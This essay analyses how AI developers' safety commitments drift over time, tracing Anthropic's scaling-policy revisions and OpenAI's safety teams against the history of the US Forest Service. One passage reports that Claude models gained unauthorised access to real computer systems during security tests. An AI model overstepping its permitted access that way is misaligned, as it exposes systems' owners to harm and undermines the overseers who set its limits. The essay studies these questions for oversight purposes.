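In a footnote to its safety policy, Anthropic said it would not judge its models' risks by comparing them with other companies' models, because a rival having a dangerous model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. But Anthropic also warned that the policy would evolve, and set out a formal process for changing it.

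The first big revision came in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by restating the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but later passages are less strict. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that were quicker or simpler to put in place.

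Zhu is a little harsh in treating this as a silent weakening of the pause commitment. The temporary measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the full standard. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic also still promised to pause training in one situation, when a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. But where Anthropic would once have had to stop, it could now continue if two of its own officers judged the temporary measures good enough.

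Anthropic announced two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. It made this change shortly before it had to meet the standard, as it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

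Anthropic's conduct in this period was fairly good, at least by its own account. On its web page for the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the lapses it found in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk. It responded to the late tests partly by relaxing the policy, extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

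When Anthropic's models approached the ASL-3 threshold, the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, but applied the safeguards anyway. It also built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and says the policy prompted it to build them.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The first was that the policy's thresholds had proved vague in practice. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

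Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

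Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a developer that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes some duty to delay, in an appendix to its July version, 3.4. The duty covers only "highly capable" models, which either could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong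 safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither duty applies in a close race against a competitor that lacks strong safety measures, which is when the commercial pressure to carry on would be greatest.

The definition of "highly capable" has changed as well. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Anthropic reworded this in April and again in July. Under the July wording, it would not count steady or slowing overall progress as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress were much faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that in this case the trend might well continue rather than speed up. The change may be sensible, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy. But it is drift in the broad sense used for forest rules, because it alters when the duties to delay begin while their wording stays the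 same.

In return, Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other safety work, though it describes these as public goals and not "hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, including one to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place. Outside experts must review a report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Later versions of the policy let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request a review and approve the reviewers.

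Anthropic may also use the Risk Reports to defend a decision to go ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, an argument the 2023 footnote ruled out. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, and Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks the risk is significant in absolute terms.

Zhu counts 56 commitments that the rewrite weakened, removed or relocated, four that it strengthened and 26 that it added. Zhu classes the end of the pause commitment as announced, because Anthropic explained at length why it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". That classification is generous, since the announcement never uses the word "pause". The announcement also omits 27 changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up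 copies for five of its revisions, but not for this one, the largest that Zhu traced.

Critics have called version 3.0 a broken promise. In Anthropic's defence, it did not lower the protections already in place, and it commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 safeguards. It also followed its rules for changing the policy, and made the change before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not have to violate the policy as written. But it did not keep the promise it made to the public in 2023. That promise was valuable because it settled in advance what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew the promise once that began to look likely, as Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency would predict.

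### A delay that no rule required

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

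Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making its models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company had joined the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The decision is more striking because Anthropic told its new shareholders about the delay within two weeks of their first chance to trade.

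Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's steps as "voluntary and unilateral". Nothing in the July policy clearly required the delay, though since April the policy had stated that Anthropic could pause even when it was not required to. Anthropic thus did something close to what it had promised in 2023, although it had since removed that promise.

This counts against the view that developers hold back only when a rule forces them to. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will hold back again. The passage on the delay does not include a test that the model's security or alignment must pass before training can start, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has met its higher standard. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have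 done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were fake, somebody inside would probably reveal it. Moving 100 people is harder to explain as routine. But this restraint would not bind the next head of Anthropic, just as a forester who fells less than the allowable cut for one year leaves the next forester with more trees and the same rules.

According to Ortutay, Amodei proposes blocking the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He does not want the company to rely on voluntary restraint. His proposal is close to Anthropic's original pause commitment but would bind every developer. He still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

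Other writers on AI safety gave the essay a mixed reception. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Six weeks is a tiny fraction of that time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more sceptical of the company's record, and writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

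### The White House commitments

Anthropic publishes an unusual amount about its own conduct. The broadest attempt to check what companies did after making a promise covers an older, vaguer set of voluntary commitments, which seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and helping people to recognise AI-generated content.

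In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. One question was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. For each question, a company scored one point if they found enough evidence that it had done what the question described, and zero otherwise.

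The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher, but Apple had only five months to produce evidence.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. Some of these low scores may have causes other than poor security. Some of the companies largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect, and others may have good security that they prefer not to describe to potential thieves.

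The same problem affects most of the scores. Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it gets the same zero as one that ignored it. A high score can also mislead, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. The 53% therefore doesn't measure how many promises companies kept or what the commitments achieved.

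The wording of the commitments made them harder to assess. The companies that signed in July 2023 made commitments about models more powerful than anything then on the market. By September the scope had changed to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which could be a very different set for a company with weaker models. The text also did not specify what would count as fulfilling a commitment, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own test, well after the companies had signed.

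The commitments that companies made to the Biden administration are still in place, although its executive order on AI was later rescinded. Leaving them in place was easy, however, because the White House had set up no way to monitor them and no penalty for ignoring them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that each company publish a report after six months describing what it has done about each commitment and whether it would have done the same without the promise.

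## Can an organisation train its staff to keep a policy?

The White House had no way to check on the companies that signed its commitments. In the 1950s the US Forest Service found it similarly hard to check on its own employees. Each district ranger ran a stretch of public forest, often far from any colleague or superior. Rangers fought fires, managed commercial uses of the land, and dealt constantly with local businesses that wanted more from it. A ranger could easily have come to put those businesses' wishes ahead of national policy, and headquarters might not have found out for years.

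Yet the rangers mostly followed the policy. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tried to explain why in *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of five rangers in different parts of the country. If Kaufman was right, an organisation can keep a policy as its staff change by choosing, training and watching its people well. That would matter a great deal for AI developers because they face few outside checks.

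### How the service kept its rangers in line

The Forest Service settled as many decisions as it could in advance. Its manual set out how to handle the cases rangers were likely to meet, so a ranger arranging a timber sale could look up the terms instead of bargaining from scratch with the local mill. Rangers also had to keep detailed official diaries, and inspectors from higher offices visited the districts to check the work against the paperwork. A ranger who ignored the manual had to hide this both in the records and from the inspectors. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a podcast episode on the book, describes these records as one of the main controls on rangers who worked alone.

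The service regularly moved rangers to other districts to keep them from siding with the locals. Transfers also meant that a successor would soon read the old ranger's files. Nearly all the recruits were foresters with much the same education. The service filled its senior posts from within, so an ambitious ranger had to impress foresters who had risen the same way.

Over time these practices led rangers to identify with the service and treat its aims as their own. This was the most valuable result, because a ranger who wants to follow the policy needs little inspection. A 1970 study by Hall, Schneider and Nygren found that identification with the service grew more with years of employment than with promotion.

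The system had limits even in its best years. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, point out that Kaufman found three national policies that the rangers had effectively blocked: the control of private forestry, the deliberate burning of undergrowth, and land purchases. The rangers resisted partly because the policies conflicted with their own values. Kaufman's explanation was that people join with opinions of their own and do not give them all up.

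### Loyal to what?

In 1981 Ben Twight ran a national survey that included 400 district rangers. Twight and two colleagues, Lyden and Tuchmann, concluded that the rangers thought much like the timber and grazing interests that used the national forests, and were "strongly at odds with their environmental constituency". They blamed the methods Kaufman had described, arguing that a service that hired from one profession, promoted from within and kept moving its staff around was unlikely to promote anyone who sympathised with environmental groups. They saw little chance of dissent developing inside the service.

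By then the rangers' loyalty to the service no longer clearly meant loyalty to public policy. A 1976 law had given the national forests many goals, some of them conflicting, and left the service to decide which came first. The service had put timber first in practice since the Second World War, and officers who had spent their careers meeting timber targets were likely to apply the same priority when they interpreted the new law. Training had preserved the service's own customary policy rather than the balance Congress had asked for.

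Brown and Harris repeated 13 of the survey's questions in the summer of 1990. They wrote to 344 randomly chosen district rangers and received usable answers from 246 (72%). They also wrote to 124 forest supervisors, the rangers' immediate superiors, and received usable answers from 70 (56%). The earlier survey had covered 57 supervisors. The first four rows below use a scale from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable). In the last row, 1 is the strongest preference for protecting the environment and 7 the strongest for economic growth.

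| Average answer | Rangers, 1981 | Rangers, 1990 | Supervisors, 1981 | Supervisors, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More wood production | 2.35 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.99 |
| Herbicides on brush | 1.96 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 3.40 |
| More livestock forage | 2.23 | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.01 |
| Development for recreation | 2.13 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.60 |
| Environment or growth | 4.70 | 2.57 | 4.54 | 2.88 |

The rangers' views moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 questions. The exception was whether visitors should pay for services such as recreation, where the average hardly changed. The largest shift on forest policy was over wood production, which rangers had mildly favoured in 1981 and clearly opposed by 1990.

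Missing replies cannot explain a change of this size. If all 98 rangers who did not reply in 1990 had held the average view of 1981, the overall score on wood production would still have been about 3.47. Brown and Harris give no response rate for the 1981 survey, so the earlier figure can't be checked in the same way. The wording of the question may account for some of the shift. It asked about increasing production, and the national forests were producing timber at or near record levels in the 1980s, so someone with unchanged views might have thought production was already high enough. But answers to the general question about the environment and growth shifted just as sharply, and that question did not mention timber.

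### New people or changed minds?

The average ranger in 1990 had worked for the service for about 20 years, up from 18.6 in 1981, so most of the 1990 rangers must have joined long before the first survey. This rules out the simplest generational explanation, that younger rangers had replaced the older ones.

The arrival of new professions does not explain much either, at least directly. Foresters still held most of the ranger and supervisor posts, although a court had ordered the service to diversify its workforce and wildlife biologists and hydrologists were working alongside foresters on planning teams. The newcomers may have influenced foresters through daily contact, and Brown and Harris expected this influence to grow as the newcomers rose through the ranks.

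So either rangers changed their minds, or the service promoted different people to the job. The two surveys sampled different groups, so we cannot tell from them how much each contributed. But we can roughly estimate how many new rangers it would have taken for promotion alone to explain the shift. Suppose no ranger's views changed and those still in post were typical of rangers in 1981. Even if every new ranger had given the most hostile answer possible on wood production, new rangers would have had to make up 59% of the total to bring the average to 3.91. If they had averaged a more realistic 4.5, the figure would be 73%. Nine years of transfers and retirements could have replaced that many, but it is hard to believe that the replacements were so unlike their predecessors, so changed minds probably explain a good deal of the shift.

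Either way, the result is a problem for Kaufman's theory. The typical ranger of 1990 had spent about eleven years in the service by 1981, and had gone through much the same training and transfers as the rangers who favoured more timber. Long service had not fixed their views on what the forests were for. Meanwhile, the public had become more worried about logging and endangered species, and rangers read the same news as everyone else.

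Rangers and supervisors still held similar views after both had changed their minds. Brown and Harris found no statistically significant difference between the two ranks on any question in either year, though with so few supervisors, modest differences would have been hard to detect. Kaufman's methods may be better at getting staff to agree with one another than at keeping them committed to a particular policy.

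The service did not reward the new views, either. In a smaller survey in 1989, employees thought that it should reward professional competence, care for healthy ecosystems and concern for future generations. They reported that these were among the qualities it rewarded least, and that it most rewarded loyalty, meeting targets and promoting its image. The same year, some employees founded a group to press for reform from within. Supervisors had also begun writing open letters to the head of the service, and one letter warned that its mission statement, "Caring for the land and serving people", might remain rhetoric. These critics objected to how the service was run because they were loyal to its stated purpose.

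### Whether attitudes matter

The political scientist Paul Culhane doubted that the rangers' opinions made much difference. In a reply to Twight, he argued that managers had less freedom than ever to ignore outside pressure, and "arguably, no freedom at all". Brown and Harris disagree, because vague laws leave officials a lot to decide. They asked the officers whether the service could do little to change the most important policies on national forests, and 65% disagreed. People tend to overrate their own influence, so this is weak evidence. Brown and Harris also accept that Congress controlled the money and set timber targets, and that a change of attitude is necessary but not sufficient for a real change in management.

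Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, objects more broadly that Kaufman treated the service's relations with the outside world as mostly irrelevant to how it controlled its staff. Fleischman compares the service of the 1950s with two organisations that have similar structures but poorer results, today's Forest Service and India's forest departments. Fleischman attributes the difference to politics, including how far the public agrees on an agency's goals and how much corruption there is. Policy can drift where people disagree about the goals, because coalitions of officials and outsiders use the agency's day-to-day running to get results they could not get by changing the law.

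The comparison with India shows that an agency can adopt much of Kaufman's structure without getting the same results, but the two countries differ in too many ways for it to prove that politics was the cause. The American rangers of the 1950s may have followed policy so well partly because few powerful people wanted them to do anything else. An AI developer works under much heavier pressure from investors, customers and governments, so it should expect good training to achieve less.

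### How long AI developers keep their staff

AI developers have had little time to train anyone in this way. SignalFire (2025), published by a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, gives retention figures. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes them as the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. Fortune (2026) reports later figures from the data firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left. The growth rates below are for research and engineering staff since 2022 and come from Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent*.

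| Developer | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth | Share with over two years' service, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 62% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 26% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not given | not calculated |

The last column is a calculation from the growth rates. A company whose staff grows by 152% a year is more than six times as large after two years, so even if nobody leaves, only 16% of its staff can have been there for two years. Growth has not been perfectly steady, so these figures are rough, but they show that Anthropic, which keeps its people best, may also have the least experienced workforce. By comparison, the average district ranger had about two decades in the service.

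The other columns also need careful reading. A fast-growing company has many hires for each departure even if an ordinary share of its staff leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that Anthropic and OpenAI are too young and too small for their retention figures to be very informative. If the two-year rates continued, about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and 2% of OpenAI's would still be there after 20 years. The true figures might be higher, since people are often most likely to leave a job in their first few years.

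Staff who leave AI developers often go to a competitor. Zeki found that DeepMind hired about twelve people for every departure in the second quarter of 2023 but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the last year of that period, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that in one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. The Forest Service promoted its own foresters, but AI developers recruit senior people who learned their habits elsewhere. Such hiring can spread good practices between companies, but it makes it harder for each company to pass on the reasons behind its promises.

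### OpenAI's superalignment team

A commitment is especially fragile if only a few employees feel responsible for it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had obtained by then. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team.

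Both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, so even if it had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew. If that power had doubled every year, the share would have fallen to 2.5% after three years. The wording also left it unclear how much the team should get in any given year, so its leaders could not easily show that the company was behind.

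Time inconsistency also helps to explain what happened. The promise was useful at once, because it signalled to researchers that OpenAI took the problem seriously. It became harder to keep later, when the team wanted chips that other teams could use to build products. Once Sutskever and Leike had gone, no one of the same rank was responsible for demanding the rest of what had been promised. In the Forest Service, by contrast, every ranger and supervisor was supposed to carry out its policies as part of the ordinary job.

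OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work several times. In July 2026 its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research under a single executive, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

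There is a reasonable case for the merger. Safety researchers who work closely with the people building a model may find problems sooner, and everyone involved may come to see safety as part of the job, as the rangers did with their manual. The danger is that the executive who wants the model finished also decides how much testing it needs. The German states avoided this problem in their forests by having separate commissioners draw up the long-term plans. A merged team needs a similar outside check, however committed its members are to safety.

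### Anthropic moves its staff

Anthropic has moved people from building models to making them safe. In the months before November 2026, it indefinitely transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

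Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so 100 people are about 2% of its staff. They are a larger share of its technical staff, and experienced researchers are hard to replace, so its other projects would probably suffer more than the percentage suggests. People who have trained frontier models also know where the weak points are.

These transfers have little in common with the Forest Service's, though. The service routinely moved its rangers so that none of them became too attached to one place. Anthropic's leaders made a single decision, and they could reverse it if the next model falls behind schedule. A developer that wanted the effect Kaufman described would rotate most of its researchers through safety work for a year or so and make that a normal step towards promotion. Its future leaders would then at least know what the safeguards were for.

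The transfers came during a public argument over whether Anthropic still had the culture it began with. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its offices called for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

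One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment science work agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*.

Anthropic replies that it still puts safety at the centre. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Amodei told the audience at the listing that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. But in August the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that Amodei had privately warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. The report is second-hand, but it would be surprising if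 a company that grew so fast and paid so well had kept recruiting only people who believed in the mission.

None of this evidence measures the culture directly. Five people are a tiny sample of a company this size, and unhappy former employees are more likely to talk to reporters. The company's own statements are hardly neutral. A repeated anonymous survey, like the one of the rangers, would be much better evidence. It could ask employees whether they would delay a release over a failed safety test, and whether they think their managers would support them.

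The criticism from inside the company may be a good sign. A senior employee who publicly agrees with someone who has just resigned evidently does not put loyalty to the company above everything else. But such people may leave, as Coxon did and as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and each departure removes someone who would have argued for the commitment.

### Staff who can say no

AI researchers have bargaining power that rangers never had, because competing companies badly want to hire them. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation towards working with state lawmakers, but OpenAI says its positions depend mainly on how quickly its technology is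 advancing. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition on pacing AI development.

Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the effect is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce.

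This pressure works only for commitments that the researchers care about. They may all object to a reckless release but care little about a promise to publish test results every six months. Companies also limit what staff may do. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust it needed to keep its systems safe.

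The developers have partial versions of several of Kaufman's methods. Their safety frameworks resemble the manual, but leave many of the hardest decisions to senior staff and are easy to rewrite. Computer systems can record work in far more detail than a diary, although the company controls the records. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which is closer to inspection. Promotion from within is weak when companies keep hiring one another's senior staff. Many employees identify strongly with AI safety, but they may identify with it more than with their employer, and that will not necessarily keep them in the job.

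### When the staff are AI systems

All of this assumes that people do most of the work, and Anthropic intends to change that. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is to make AI that builds better AI. AI workers would suit some of Kaufman's methods well, because copies of a model have all had the same training and are more uniform than any group of foresters. They also do not grow attached to a district or leave for a competitor.

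Anthropic trains its Claude models using something like a manual, a document that describes how they should behave. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes taking a job there to help design this document. A rule in such a document, good or bad, can influence every copy of a model at once, whereas the damage from one ranger misreading the manual was usually confined to one district.

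Current models do not reliably follow the spirit of their instructions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Anthropic blames its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both faults in the models would undermine a manual, since a worker determined to finish a job can usually find a reading of the rules that permits it.

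Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to test a precaution against handing over the work too quickly, by waiting 14 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The delay is a little like a probation period, and two weeks is short for finding faults that a model might show only occasionally.

Replacing people with AI would also make a change of leadership more dangerous. A new head of the Forest Service inherited thousands of officers with settled views, and needed years to replace or persuade them. A new head of an AI developer could order changes to the document, retrain the models, and have a workforce with different priorities within months. Human researchers could object, but threatening to resign would have little effect once the company no longer needed them.

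Researchers therefore have more power to protect these commitments now than they may have later. They could ask for a formal say over who can change the models' instructions and for the right to see every change. Anthropic has created a special class of shares for its employees, but these shares carry votes only on certain matters (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

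## How does a public agency abandon a policy without repealing it?

Official policy on logging in the US national forests changed far less than the amount of timber cut. An 1897 law made it one purpose of the forests "to furnish a continuous supply of timber". Foresters understood this as sustained yield, a term that is still in the rules. Yet the yearly cut roughly quadrupled between 1950 and 1987. District rangers turned against more logging during the 1980s, just as the cut reached its highest level ever. By 2000, the yearly cut was about 80% below its 1987 level.

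Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Timber Harvesting on Federal Lands* (2022). The harvest figures for 1950 and 1960 are from Roth and Harmon's *The Forest Service in the Environmental Era* (1995), and the peak year, 1987, is from Resources for the Future's *Will Increased Timber Harvesting on Federal Lands Reduce Growing Wildfire Hazards?* The figure for 2000 is from the Forest Service's own records, and the one for 2025 is from E&E News' *Trump's timber production goals fall short*. A board foot is the volume of a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.

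| Year | Cut on national forests (billion board feet) | Share of all US timber |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1940s | 1 to 3 | 2% (1940) |
| 1950 | about 3 | 9% (1952) |
| 1960 | about 9 | 16% (1962) |
| 1987 | over 12 | 13% (1986) |
| 2000 | about 2.5 | 5% (1997) |
| 2025 | 2.5 | not given |

### One term, two policies

Early in the twentieth century, American foresters took sustained yield to mean cutting no more than a forest grew. Parry, Vaux and Dennis described in 1983 how the Forest Service came to use the term for converting old forest into a regulated one, much like the German foresters' normal forest.

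The difference is very large in a forest of old trees. Suppose the 1,000-hectare forest from the earlier examples is all old growth and holds 600 m³ per hectare. Trees die and rot about as fast as others grow, so the forest adds no wood on balance, and foresters who may cut only the growth can cut nothing.

Now suppose they want a normal forest with an 80-year rotation. They fell and replant 12.5 hectares a year, which gives them 7,500 m³ of wood annually for 80 years. By then the old forest is gone, and the new one supplies 5,000 m³ a year, a third less. Both policies count as sustained yield.

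The American forester Hanzlik had published a formula for such forests in 1922:

allowable cut = volume of mature timber / rotation + growth of the younger stands.

The formula gives 7,500 m³ for the example, or 10,000 m³ if the forester chooses a 60-year rotation. It treats old trees only as stock to use up, which made sense to foresters who thought old stands were stagnant and feared a timber famine.

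The Forest Service also raised its official limit on logging in the national forests, from 6.9 billion board feet or more in 1953 to 11.2 billion in 1961, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is an increase of up to 62% in eight years, far more than the trees could have grown. Better inventories and new roads into remote timber may explain part of it. With the higher limit, loggers could triple the harvest during the 1950s and still finish the decade below the national limit.

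### Who gained from a larger cut

Selling timber also brought in money, some of which the Forest Service kept. Roth and Harmon describe the receipts as going to the general Treasury, and much of the money did, but Congress also set up several funds from which the service could spend timber receipts, sometimes without a new appropriation. The oldest major fund dates from 1930, when the Knutson-Vandenberg Act let the service keep part of a buyer's payment to replant the land. In 1976 Congress extended this to wildlife habitat and other improvements in the area of the sale. A ranger who wanted to repair a damaged stream could therefore sometimes pay for the work by selling the trees around it.

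Local governments had a similar interest. From 1908, a quarter of the receipts went to the states for roads and schools in the counties where the forests lay, so a county that objected to a timber sale was putting part of its own school budget at risk. Congress did not offer counties payments independent of the harvest until 2000, after most of the timber money had gone.

Congress also steered the service through its yearly budget. MacCleery, in *Re-inventing the United States Forest Service*, writes that the budget process "encouraged and directed the agency to maintain high levels of commodity outputs". The service gave its managers targets for each use of the forest, and these targets grew every year, according to the US Forest Service's *Managing Multiple Uses on National Forests, 1905-1995*. Supervisors had to explain why they missed a timber target, but they usually didn't have to explain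 felling the last old trees in a valley to meet one, because nobody had set a comparable target for old forest.

The service's staff grew from 9,100 in 1955 to over 19,500 in 1975, and most of the new employees were foresters and engineers who prepared timber sales and built roads. The service also encouraged sawmill towns to grow beside the forests by promising them a reliable supply of timber. By the 1970s, the service, the counties, the mills and the relevant committees of Congress all stood to lose from a smaller harvest, and none of them needed to repeal sustained yield to prevent one.

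### Two laws that left the choice open

The Forest Service asked for the Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act of 1960. Timber companies wanted to cut more of the old growth, while wilderness groups wanted the cutting to stop. The service hoped a law would help it resist both, and some of its existing policies had a doubtful legal basis. The act told it to manage the forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water, wildlife and fish, in whatever combination best met the needs of the American people, not necessarily the one that earned the most money or produced the most goods.

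The act did not tell the service how much of each use to provide, so almost any mix could comply. It defined sustained yield as a high level of regular output, maintained forever without harming the productivity of the land. This definition could justify more logging at least as well as less. Roth and Harmon cite the political scientist Dennis Le Master, who thought the act gave the service a direction but was a poor legal tool for settling disputes. The timber harvest exceeded 10 billion board feet in some years of that decade.

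Congress passed the next law after a court unexpectedly enforced an old one. The 1897 act allowed the service to sell only "dead, matured or large growth" trees, and required foresters to mark them first. Opponents of clear-cutting in West Virginia sued, and in 1975 a federal appeals court agreed that the practice broke the act. Taken literally, the ruling threatened logging on national forests across the country. Congress responded with the National Forest Management Act of 1976, which replaced the old wording.

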